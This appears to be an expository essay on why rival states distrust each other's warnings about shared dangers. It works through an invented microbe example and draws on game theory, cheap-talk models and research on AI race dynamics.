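# Disagreement About Shared Dangers and Distrust of Rivals' Safety Warnings

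## What are safety appeals between rivals, and how can they fail?

A safety appeal is one rival's public or private call for joint restraint or precaution, on the ground that both face a shared danger. A danger is shared if the disaster would harm both rivals no matter which one caused it. States have made such appeals to one another about nuclear weapons since the 1940s and about artificial intelligence (AI) more recently, and the receiving side has often refused. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a scheme to preserve the American monopoly on the bomb. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. China's foreign ministry then complained of "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb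 China's AI development* (2026).

In an invented example, two neighbouring rival states, Arvia and Belmark, are each engineering a soil microbe that would free their farmers from imported fertiliser. Whichever country uses the microbe first will grow cheaper grain and sell it to everyone else. Arvia is about a year ahead when its biologists find signs that the microbe can mutate into a strain that kills wheat roots. Wind and rivers would carry that strain over the border within a season, so an accident in either country would cause famine in both. This famine is the shared danger. Arvia's government then makes a safety appeal by writing to Belmark's government to propose that both halt field trials for two years while their scientists study the problem.

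Only some of the dangers of a risky technology are shared. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people: a rival might get there first, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. War and loss of control would hurt both sides, but being overtaken would hurt only one, since the other gains by it. Belmark is a year behind, and its ministers will have both kinds of danger in mind when they open Arvia's letter.

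### The security dilemma

Two countries often find it hard to agree about a danger even when it would starve them both. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt to explain why. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, which is the outcome each of them likes best. A hunter's second choice is to chase a rabbit while the others wait, and the third is for everyone to chase rabbits. The worst outcome is to wait while someone else runs off. A hunter's only reason to desert is therefore the fear that another will. There are many grounds for that fear, since another hunter may misunderstand the situation, chase a rabbit on impulse, or have doubts about a third. Voicing these worries makes matters worse, because the others then expect the speaker to leave and become readier to leave themselves.

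International politics adds a further difficulty, the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts that John Herz coined the concept in the early 1950s. Herbert Butterfield, who developed a very similar one at the same time, saw no prospect of leaders overcoming the suspicion it bred. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would open Britain to conquest, whereas no British naval victory could bring an army nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain. But the Germans knew that the ships guarding Britain's sea lanes could also seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever the British government intended.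 Good intentions would not have removed this danger, because no government can bind its successors to them.

Scholars disagree about how strongly the security dilemma pushes states to compete. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. Jervis thought its strength varied, mainly with how much a state is harmed when it cooperates and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated need not cheat first, because it can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was secure enough to live with a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe all but certain. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.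 Belmark's answer will therefore depend a good deal on whether its ministers think the country could recover if it honestly held back for two years while Arvia cheated.

### One warning, two readings

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how conflicts grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes them.

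In the spiral model, conflict grows because states misread each other's defensive acts as hostile, so the remedy is reassurance. One government threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and hardens its position instead. The first then concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, and two sides with only minor differences can end up at war.

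In the deterrence model, conflict grows because an aggressor sees weakness. One government makes a concession, hoping for goodwill. The other concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. It may keep dismissing the first government's threats even after that government has begun to mean them, which can lead to a war it did not intend. The model's remedy is to stand firm from the start.

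Each model recommends what the other warns against. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma, in which states that seek only security can still fuel a competition, as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict process that reinforces itself, and treats the security dilemma as one of three causes. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds a psychological explanation. Policymakers underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that the other side forced them into it, and assume that the other side knows this. They therefore see a frightened reaction as unprovoked malice.

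Suppose Belmark's foreign minister holds the spiral model and sees Arvia's letter as an opening. On this view, the Arvians are frightened, and inspections, shared data and a civil reply can reduce their fear. A refusal would alarm them, and they would hurry their own trials for fear of Belmark's, bringing the famine closer. The defence minister holds the deterrence model and sees the letter as a manoeuvre. On this view, Arvia wants Belmark's programme stopped and has found a respectable way to ask. If Belmark agrees, the Arvians will learn that alarming letters work and will ask for more next year. Both ministers have read the same letter, and its wording doesn't support one reading over the other.

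Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that even two purely defensive states, both ready to answer a genuine concession in kind, would each be likely to suspect the other of using friendly gestures to get it to lower its guard. Each would also hesitate to make such gestures, for fear of looking weak. Presumably, the same fear keeps rivals from issuing some honest warnings.

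Which minister is right depends on facts about Arvia. The handout lists several that bear on the choice between conciliation and firmness, including whether the other state is an aggressor and knows it, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether granting its request would increase its power to take more. The last complicates safety appeals, because a halt might strengthen Arvia even if everything it said about the wheat were true. A halt that left both programmes where they stood would give Arvia little leverage for further demands. But Arvia might gain a great deal if the halt let it use its year's lead to build up grain exports, and with them a hold over Belmark's food supply.

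Watching what Arvia does will not reliably settle the question either. Jervis observes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that if behaviour showed which, states would presumably recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. Historians go to the archives for that reason, but they still find that one motive serves another, so whether an act looks offensive or defensive depends on how far back they trace its purpose. Recent scholarship suggests that Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the Western powers over West Berlin, which sounds offensive. But he probably cared about West Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons and prop up the East German regime, which sounds defensive.

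### Disagreement and distrust

Belmark might turn Arvia down out of disagreement, because its ministers believe the Arvians are sincere but think the danger is small, or out of distrust, because they doubt the Arvians' motive. Historians of the Cold War make the same distinction. Jervis notes that when scholars judge a state's demands for security unreasonable, they then argue over whether the demands were sincere but misguided or mostly a cover for other aims, usually expansion.

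Rivals who disagree about a danger can think they are playing different games. In the Stag Hunt, both sides' first choice is joint restraint. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other standard model, each side does best by cheating while the other cooperates, and cheating is the only rational move if they play only once. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) imagines an American government close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The government gives itself a 90 per cent chance of controlling the result and a 10 per cent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. The paper argues that dangers of that order make a race a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. Each side prefers mutual restraint, but does better to race if the other races. If the 10 per cent is reduced to nearly zero, winning alone may become the best outcome again. Arvia's ministers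 believe they are proposing restraint that would benefit both countries, while Belmark's ministers see only a rival asking them to give up an advantage.

Disagreement and distrust call for different responses. If Belmark disagrees about the danger, Arvia can send evidence, such as samples of the mutant strain, and invite Belmark's biologists to repeat the tests. If Belmark distrusts Arvia, evidence from an Arvian laboratory does much less, because Belmark doubts the laboratory as well as the ministry. Changing the terms so that Arvia no longer profits from the halt would help, as would evidence from someone Belmark already believes.

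In practice the two failures reinforce each other. A receiver who sees little danger has to explain why a competent rival is warning of it, and the easiest explanation is that the rival wants something. Suppose Belmark's ministers are sure Arvia would warn them if the danger were real, and think there is a 30 per cent chance it would send the same letter as a trick if the danger were not real. (This ignores honest error for simplicity.) Their prior, the probability they gave the danger before the letter came, is 5 per cent. After reading the letter, they should put the danger at about 15 per cent and the chance of a trick at about 85 per cent. With a prior of 50 per cent, they should put the chance of a trick at only about 23 per cent. Their opinion of Arvia's honesty is the same in both cases, so the extra suspicion comes from the disagreement about wheat.

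Distrust can also sustain disagreement about the danger. Once Belmark's ministers have decided that the letter is a trick, they discount whatever Arvian scientists publish next, so their estimate of the danger stays low. If they announce their suspicion, they act like the doubting hunter Jervis described. The Arvians conclude that Belmark will continue its trials, so they resume their own, and Belmark's ministers take this as proof that Arvia never believed in the danger.

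### Four possibilities

A receiver who wants to think clearly about an appeal has four possibilities to weigh.

| The appeal is | What lies behind Arvia's letter | If Belmark refuses | If Belmark agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | Arvia's ministers believe in the danger, and it is real | Both countries risk famine | Both gain time to prevent it |
| Sincere and mistaken | They believe in the danger, but the microbe is safe | Belmark loses nothing but some goodwill | Both lose two years of cheap grain |
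| Insincere | They do not believe what they wrote | The trick fails | Belmark loses ground, and more if Arvia cheats |
| Made from mixed motives | They believe in the danger and would also like to keep their lead | Both risk famine, if the danger is real | The danger recedes and Arvia stays ahead |

The table's rows can overlap because they combine the question of whether the sender believes the warning with the question of whether it is true. Somebody in Arvia's trade ministry could invent a root disease to frighten Belmark, and the next season's trials could then produce a real one. Proving that an appeal was insincere therefore doesn't prove that the danger is absent, although receivers often assume it does. An appeal made from mixed motives may also be right or wrong about the danger.

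Mixed motives are probably the norm, because joint restraint hardly ever affects two rivals equally. A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, while a pause that affects only the leader gives the other side time to catch up. Political scientists use the term relative gains for what one rival gains compared with the other. Arvia's halt would spare both countries a famine and also keep Arvia a year ahead, but that advantage doesn't make the microbe any less dangerous. An honest sender would often stand to gain too, so the mere existence of an advantage is weak evidence of bad faith.

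Economists know a similar pattern in domestic regulation, which Bruce Yandle, a regulatory economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, named in 1983. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes how Baptists lobby openly for laws that close bars on Sundays, while bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut. Yandle was explaining why costly regulations last so long. The comparison with states is imperfect because Baptists and bootleggers are different people, whereas in Arvia the biologists who fear for the wheat and the officials who want the export market work for one government, and a single minister may have both motives. Still, the parallel shows that discovering who profits from a law doesn't settle whether drinking is harmful.

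No sharp line separates an appeal with mixed motives from a ploy, which is a safety appeal whose sender either does not believe it or makes it mainly to slow, bind or discredit the rival. Because a sender can believe its warning and still be using it as a ploy, the difficulty is in judging its main motive. A fair test is whether Arvia would still have written if the halt had meant losing its lead. Belmark cannot test this directly, but it can look at the terms Arvia proposes. If Arvia offered to hand over its year of trial data along with the warning, it would be giving up much of what a schemer would want to keep. If it instead proposed that the halt begin the week after its own last trial, the defence minister would have a point.

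## How does disagreement about the size of a danger block cooperation?

Suppose Belmark's ministers take Arvia's letter as honest. They may still refuse the halt, and for sound reasons. A state that consults only its own interest should accept joint restraint when

(the fall in the chance of disaster it expects) × (its loss from disaster) > its cost of restraint.

In this example, a famine would cost each country 1,000 and a two-year halt would cost each 20. Arvia's biologists think the halt would cut the chance of famine by 10 percentage points, say from 12 per cent to 2. That reduction is worth 100 to Arvia, five times the cost of the halt, so Arvia accepts. Belmark's biologists expect a reduction of only 1 point, which is worth 10 to Belmark, half the cost of the halt, so Belmark refuses. The two governments agree on the loss from a famine and the cost of a halt, and both have calculated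 correctly.

With these figures, a government breaks even if a halt cuts the danger by 2 points, and a joint halt requires both governments to expect a larger cut than that. More alarm in Arvia doesn't help, because Belmark would still expect a cut of only 1 point even if Arvia's biologists raised their figure from 10 to 40. The less worried side therefore determines whether there is a deal and how large it can be. Belmark might agree to a three-month pause for joint tests if the pause cost 2 and, on Belmark's own estimate, cut the danger by half a point, a reduction worth 5. Arvia would think this feeble, but it may be the most Belmark will accept.

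The condition depends on how much restraint would reduce the danger, which may be far less than the whole danger. Belmark could accept Arvia's figure of 12 per cent and still expect the halt to remove only 1 percentage point of it, because a third country will run the same trials anyway or because Arvia will carry on in secret. In the second case, Belmark's estimate is low because it distrusts Arvia.

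Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for a race over time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that each choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The top development speed is 1, and safety research advances at speed g. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the risk of disaster, expressed as a constant rate, is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing cannot last, because either firm gains by racing. Above (1 − g)α, racing whatever happens no longer pays for both firms, and pacing can hold. Between the two values, either racing or pacing can last. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the dividing values are 0.5 and 1.

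Fudenberg and Koh had companies in mind but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Both firms in the model know how large the risk is. But the argument for the low-risk case applies to each firm separately. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races from the safe line faces the same risk as if both raced, and earns at least as much. So a rival that believes the figure is 0.3 should race even if the other side believes it is 1.2.

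### Paying the doubter

Arvia expects to gain 80 from the halt, and Belmark expects to lose 10. Arvia could offer Belmark a side payment, meaning compensation outside the terms of the halt itself. Any payment of more than 10 and less than 80 would leave each country better off by its own estimate. For example, Arvia might offer 30, in cash or fertiliser.

States have sometimes paid each other for concessions. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Fearon adds that such bargains became harder with the rise of nationalism, because leaders now answer at home for what they trade away. A Belmark government that took Arvian money to stop a national programme would have to justify the deal to its public,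 and so would the Arvian government that sent the money.

The offer may also look suspicious. Belmark's defence minister will want to know whether Arvia is paying 30 for 100 worth of safety or for the grain market. If holding Belmark back were worth 60 to Arvia, a scheming government could bear its own cost of 20, pay the 30 and still gain 10. The payment therefore shows that the halt is worth at least 50 to Arvia, but not whether Arvia's motive is honest. Someone who already thinks the famine unlikely will take a more generous offer as a sign that Arvia has more to gain from a hidden motive.

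### A freeze costs the follower more

We have so far assumed that each country gives up only 20 by halting, which makes Arvia's proposal look more acceptable than it is. Suppose Belmark's biologists visit the Arvian laboratory and are persuaded that the halt would cut the danger by 10 points. Belmark now values the halt at 100, just as Arvia does. But it had hoped to close its one-year gap with Arvia during those two years, and a freeze removes that chance. If the chance was worth 90, Belmark's total loss from halting is 110, which exceeds the 100 it would gain, so it refuses again. The halt still fails because of relative gains, even though the two countries now agree completely about the wheat.

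Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that must each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The choice depends crucially on how bad losing control would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. Under their settings of a winner-takes-all contest, a 15 per cent chance that a racing winner loses control, and fairly good knowledge of what the technology requires, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states should each join a mutual pause once they rate loss of control as about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state has a lead that would give it a 73 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, its threshold drops to about 0.4, while the laggard's rises to about 2.8. If the lead raises that chance to 95 per cent, the laggard's threshold is about 3.9, and the leader would pause even if the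 laggard raced.

So the stronger state will tend to find restraint attractive first, and the weaker state it has to persuade needs to be several times more frightened. A smaller prize for winning makes the weaker state easier to persuade. If the loser of a safe race kept 30 per cent of what the winner got, the weaker state's threshold in the 73 per cent case would fall from 2.8 to about 1.65.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests another remedy. In its pacing pattern, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, the leader may wait for it, and both then hold to the safe line. If safety research is too far behind, however, the leader prefers to keep its lead and run the risk. For Arvia, the remedy would mean letting Belmark continue its trials for a year or handing over enough data to make them unnecessary. Letting the trials continue creates some of the danger that the halt is meant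 to prevent, so sharing data looks better, provided the data don't also make it easier to breed the dangerous strain.

### Why the estimates differ

Models of restraint mostly assume that the states already agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states fear the same loss, and leave differing beliefs to future work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets aside cases in which everyone thinks the risk from AI is low, since nobody would then make a serious effort to coordinate. That leaves the case of Arvia and Belmark, where one side is worried and the other isn't.

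Disagreement about the size of a danger looks odd in light of a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start with the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be the same. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The theorem works because an honest estimate is evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage on Econlib, call a person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Suppose both countries initially give the wheat-killing strain a 10 per cent chance of being a real threat. Each then runs a test that comes up positive four times in five if the threat is real and once in five if it isn't. Arvia's positive result raises its estimate to about 31 per cent, and Belmark's negative result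 lowers its estimate to about 3 per cent. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel, and both estimates return to 10 per cent.

Governments disagree openly, sometimes for decades, so either one of the conditions fails or somebody is reasoning badly. Fearon asked how two governments could both expect to win the same war. In his example they are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If both are sure they would win, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Their disagreement about the facts leaves no bargain that both would accept, much as it did with the halt.

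Fearon lists three sources of such conflicting estimates: emotional bias, the complexity of the world, and private information that one government has and the other lacks. Under his strict definition of rationality, only private information can explain disagreement between fully rational governments, since rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusion. Both sides would gain by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each also wants a good deal for itself, which gives it reason to exaggerate some things and hide others. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Governments keep such information secret because the secrecy helps them win.

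The safety data that would convince Belmark might also show how Arvia built its microbe. Arvia could send a summary instead, but that would be cheap talk, a message that is as easy to send when false as when true. Belmark would then no longer know what Arvia really believes, so Aumann's condition would fail.

Smith and Stam question the assumption that nations start with the same beliefs. Their *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) models two nations that bargain while they fight. The nations begin with different priors about who would eventually win, and this difference is one of the model's basic causes of war, as they explain in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006). Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that this explains too little. They argue that if priors differ because of education, advisers or national experience, those are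 differences in information, and a theorist should say what they are. Otherwise, in their view, "nations fight because they have different priors" is hardly better than "nations fight because they like to".

Fey and Ramsay also show that a common prior permits more disagreement than one might think. In one of their examples, two countries both put the chance that the first would win a war at one in three. Both then learn that a certain scenario is impossible. The first country had already excluded it, so its estimate stays at one in three. The second had counted it among the ways the first might lose, so its estimate rises to one in two. Smith and Stam replied that differing priors remain a useful way to study how rational opponents settle their disagreements through war.

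Fey and Ramsay have a point about explanation, but in practice Belmark needs to know whether either side has evidence it could share. Belmark's biologists can send Arvia their records if they have seen twenty mutant strains turn out harmless, but they have no such evidence to send if the two scientific traditions differ over whether to presume a new organism safe. Experience may eventually narrow that disagreement. In Smith and Stam's model, later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, which fits the idea that both sides learn from battles. With a shared danger, the equivalent of a battle is an outbreak in someone's wheat, and unless the outbreak is small, the two sides learn from it too late.

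Sometimes the two sides are estimating different dangers. Arvia's ministers use "the danger" to mean dead wheat, while Belmark's ministers think of an Arvian grain monopoly when they hear it. American and Chinese officials may likewise have different dangers in mind when they discuss AI.

A government may also play down a danger that would be expensive to admit. Fearon cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who traced over-optimism before wars to moods with no basis in fact. Belmark's agriculture minister has promised cheap bread and would rather not hear about root disease. The restraint condition treats the estimate of danger and the cost of restraint as separate numbers, but a high cost can lead a ministry to lower its estimate. Arvia, which would lose little from a freeze, is tempted to overstate the danger. A government that expects unwelcome news may also decide not to pay to find out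 how large the danger is. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) includes agents that must pay to learn the size of a risk, and then contribute only if it exceeds what they will tolerate.

Talking can remove a difference that comes from private information, if the listener can check what it hears. Fey and Ramsay note that two sides with a common prior will end up agreeing if they learn enough. Talking can also reveal that the two sides fear different things, and Arvia could then offer guarantees about the grain trade along with its proposal about the wheat. Talking helps much less when the two sides have different priors. The best the two governments could do then is agree in advance which test result would change whose mind. If the cause is wishful thinking, more evidence is probably the wrong remedy, and reducing what a government loses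 by admitting the danger seems more promising.

### Not knowing where the edge is

Cooperation can fail even when everyone has the same estimate of the danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student received €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool, up to ten at 10 cents each and then up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group 5 cents. But if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum. A separate €20, which couldn't be spent on chips, ensured that no one went home in debt. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made individual pledges, none of them binding.

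Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Others knew the threshold, but a spinning wheel would set the loss at between €10 and €20. For a third set of groups, the loss was fixed and the wheel would set the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips. The remaining groups faced both uncertainties.

Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm. All ten groups in that position avoided disaster, compared with eight of the ten that had full certainty. But all 20 groups that did not know the threshold suffered disaster. Sixteen of them had made it certain, and the other four had left its chance at 80 per cent or more and lost when the wheel was spun. These 20 groups had set higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, averaging about 166 chips against about 150. Yet they contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, while the groups that knew the threshold contributed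 more than 150.

The restraint condition explains why. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else is giving 15 chips, a player's fifteenth chip costs €1 and prevents a loss of €15. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that nature in effect enforces the agreement in this case. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Including the 5-cent return, the buyer gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The ten players together would gain €2, so the group benefits from the chip even though no individual has a financial reason to buy it.

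By the same arithmetic, cooperation should break down once the range of possible thresholds reaches about 16 chips, because an expensive chip then no longer pays for itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on five ranges, with 100 students in each.

| Possible threshold | Fall in the chance of disaster from one more chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
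|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 points | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 5 points | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | about 3 points | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145-to-155 condition still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. In the 140-to-160 condition, disaster struck every time. People were less honest about their pledges when they had less incentive to keep them, so a rival who breaks a promise may not have been lying about the danger. For Arvia and Belmark, vagueness about how bad a famine would be should matter less than vagueness about how many field trials the wheat can survive, since each government can tell itself that one more trial won't be the fatal one. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*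 notes that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

However, these experiments test shared uncertainty, not disagreement between rivals. Everyone in a group knew the same range and watched the same wheel. No player was ahead, had private data, or had reason to think another player's alarm was a trick.

An earlier game, described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, comes closer to showing how a low estimate of a danger affects cooperation. Six players with €40 each had ten rounds to collect €120 together, and each could give up to €4 a round. If they failed, each player had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. A player who gave a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group reached the target. A player who gave nothing and let the group fail kept €36 on average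 when the risk was 10 per cent, but only €4 when it was 90 per cent. Refusing to give therefore made sense at 10 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, only about half the groups reached the target.

Later studies have made the players unequal, but have not made them disagree about the danger. *Resource heterogeneity* varied how much money people started with. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) gave some players a higher chance of disaster than others, but the players were simulated learning agents and the difference in risk was real. To test disagreement, an experimenter would have to let half a group believe that the chance of a shared disaster was 90 per cent and the other half believe it was 10 per cent. In the six-player game, the three worried players could not make up for the others, because reaching the target alone would take all €40 that each of them had and leave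 them nothing to protect.

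## When is it reasonable to disbelieve a rival's warning?

Belmark's ministers can distrust Arvia's letter without being prejudiced. How much the letter should change their opinion depends on how likely Arvia would have been to send it if the danger were small.

Let q be Belmark's prior that the danger is great. Suppose Arvia always warns when the danger is great and warns with probability m when it isn't. With q at 20 per cent, take 100 cases like this one. In 20 of them the danger is great, and Arvia warns every time. In the other 80 the danger is small, and if m is 0.9, Arvia warns in 72. Belmark therefore receives 92 warnings, of which 20 are true, so after a warning it should put the chance of great danger at about 22 per cent. If m is 0.1, there are only 8 false warnings alongside the 20 true ones, and the figure is about 71 per cent. In general, belief after a warning should be

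q / (q + (1 − q)m).

If m is 1, the result is still q. The letter then gives Belmark no information, even if it is true and the ministers who signed it are frightened, because they would also have written it if the danger were small. Belmark can learn more from silence than from a warning. If m is 0.9, a year without a letter would show that the danger is small, since Arvia always warns of a great one.

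The value of m reflects honest error as well as dishonesty, so a sincere government that is alarmed by every new mutation also has a high m. Belmark might estimate m by counting Arvia's past warnings that no disaster followed. That count will be too high if some of the dangers were real and precautions averted them.

How low m must be for Belmark to halt depends on what Belmark would lose by halting. Suppose a halt would bring a benefit of 100 if the danger is great and none if it is small, and a loss of 50 in either case, including the ground Belmark would lose to Arvia. Belmark should then halt only if it thinks the probability of great danger is at least 50 per cent. If its estimate was 20 per cent before the warning, the warning can raise it that far only if m is 0.25 or less.

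### What words alone can convey

The rule takes m as given, but m depends on what Arvia wants. If Arvia wants Belmark to halt whatever the state of the wheat, it will send the same letter in every case. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk (Wolitzky, 2024), shows more generally that no cheap-talk message can be informative when the sender always prefers the same one of two responses. If the two sides want exactly the same thing, the sender can tell the truth. Rivals who share a danger fall somewhere between these two cases.

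Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in this case. In their standard example, also used in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), the danger θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Arvia knows θ and sends a free message, and Belmark then chooses a level of restraint, a. Belmark's payoff is −(θ − a)², so it wants restraint to match the danger. Arvia's payoff is −(θ + b − a)², so it wants restraint to exceed the danger by b, called the bias.

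Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. If Belmark took every figure at face value, Arvia would add b to each one, and Belmark would stop taking them at face value. But Arvia may still be able to say truthfully whether the danger is "low" or "high". Let x be the line between the two. On hearing "low", Belmark knows only that θ lies between 0 and x, so it chooses the midpoint, x/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + x)/2. Arvia has no reason to lie on either side of the line if, exactly at the line, it is indifferent between the two responses. Its preferred restraint there, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

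x + b = x/2 + 1/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, it falls at zero, so Arvia always says "high" and Belmark learns nothing from hearing it.

| Bias | Most grades of warning that can be credible | Where the lines fall | Belmark's restraint after each grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
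| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 or 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 whatever Arvia says |

More generally, with a bias of b, p grades are possible only if 1/p + 2b(1 − p) is above zero. Dean (2017) derives this condition in *Cheap Talk*. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven grades. At a bias of 0.2 a warning is still possible, but Arvia gives it nine times in ten, so Belmark restrains itself only slightly more than if it had heard nothing.

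Between rivals, the bias, b, is the gap between the restraint the sender wants from the receiver and the restraint the receiver would choose if it knew everything the sender knew. It doesn't measure hostility or dishonesty. Arvia's ministers could fear for the wheat and still have a large bias, because a freeze would keep Belmark a year behind. Two bitter enemies could have a small bias over a danger so grave that each would stop at once if it knew the facts. The model treats b as the same at every level of danger, which is probably wrong for rivals like these. It also assumes that Belmark knows how large b is, but the two ministers who disagree about Arvia's letter are disagreeing about the size of b.

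The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a longer exchange can do better for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. Blume and colleagues show that a channel that sometimes garbles messages can sustain some communication at any bias below 1/2. Above 1/2, no communication is possible in this example. Rivals may therefore achieve a little more by negotiating than by sending a single letter, but neither a longer exchange nor a noisy channel removes their underlying conflict.

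A government can believe some of what a rival says even when the rival has a large interest in the outcome. If Arvia always wants more restraint from Belmark, it has no motive to understate a danger, so Belmark can give more credit to an Arvian report that a strain is safe. Arvia can also make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and the probability of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if Arvia would gain equally from Belmark's dropping either of two strains, Belmark can trust Arvia about which is more dangerous, but not about whether to drop both.

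### What a deceiver could not afford

Arvia can also send a costly signal, an action that would leave an honest sender better off overall but a deceiver worse off. Suppose a deceitful Arvia would gain 10 from slowing Belmark down, while a sincere Arvia would gain 40 from joint safety. Belmark knows both figures but not which Arvia it faces. Arvia now destroys part of its seed stock, worth 25, in front of Belmark's inspectors. If this persuades Belmark to halt, a sincere Arvia comes out 15 ahead, whereas a deceitful one would lose 15 and so wouldn't do it.

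Only one of the two would pay a cost between 10 and 40, so a cost in that range lets Belmark tell them apart. Both would pay a cost below 10 and neither would pay one above 40, so in those cases Belmark would learn nothing from Arvia's choice. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of two groups whose members meet over many generations. Hostile groups imitate reassurance when it costs too little, and nobody offers it when it costs too much. At costs in between, hostile groups still imitate it sometimes, just often enough to leave the receiver undecided about whether to cooperate.

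A successful signal shows that Arvia believes its warning, but the warning may still be wrong. If Arvia's biologists sincerely raise a false alarm in one out of four cases where the danger is small, m is still 0.25 after the seed stock has gone, and Belmark's belief rises only from 20 per cent to 50 per cent.

A sincere sender can still signal its sincerity when it has an interest in the outcome. If Arvia believes the danger is real and would also gain 10 from slowing Belmark, being heeded is worth 50 to it. It would then be willing to give up more than before to be believed, while a deceiver would still give up at most 10.

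The signal fails if burning the seed does Arvia little harm, whatever the seed's price. If Arvia was about to replace the seed anyway, the government might lose only 5 by burning 25 worth of it, and a deceiver would accept that loss to gain 10. The signal also fails if Arvia can recover the loss later. A duplicate stock worth 20 in a vault would likewise reduce the real loss to 5.

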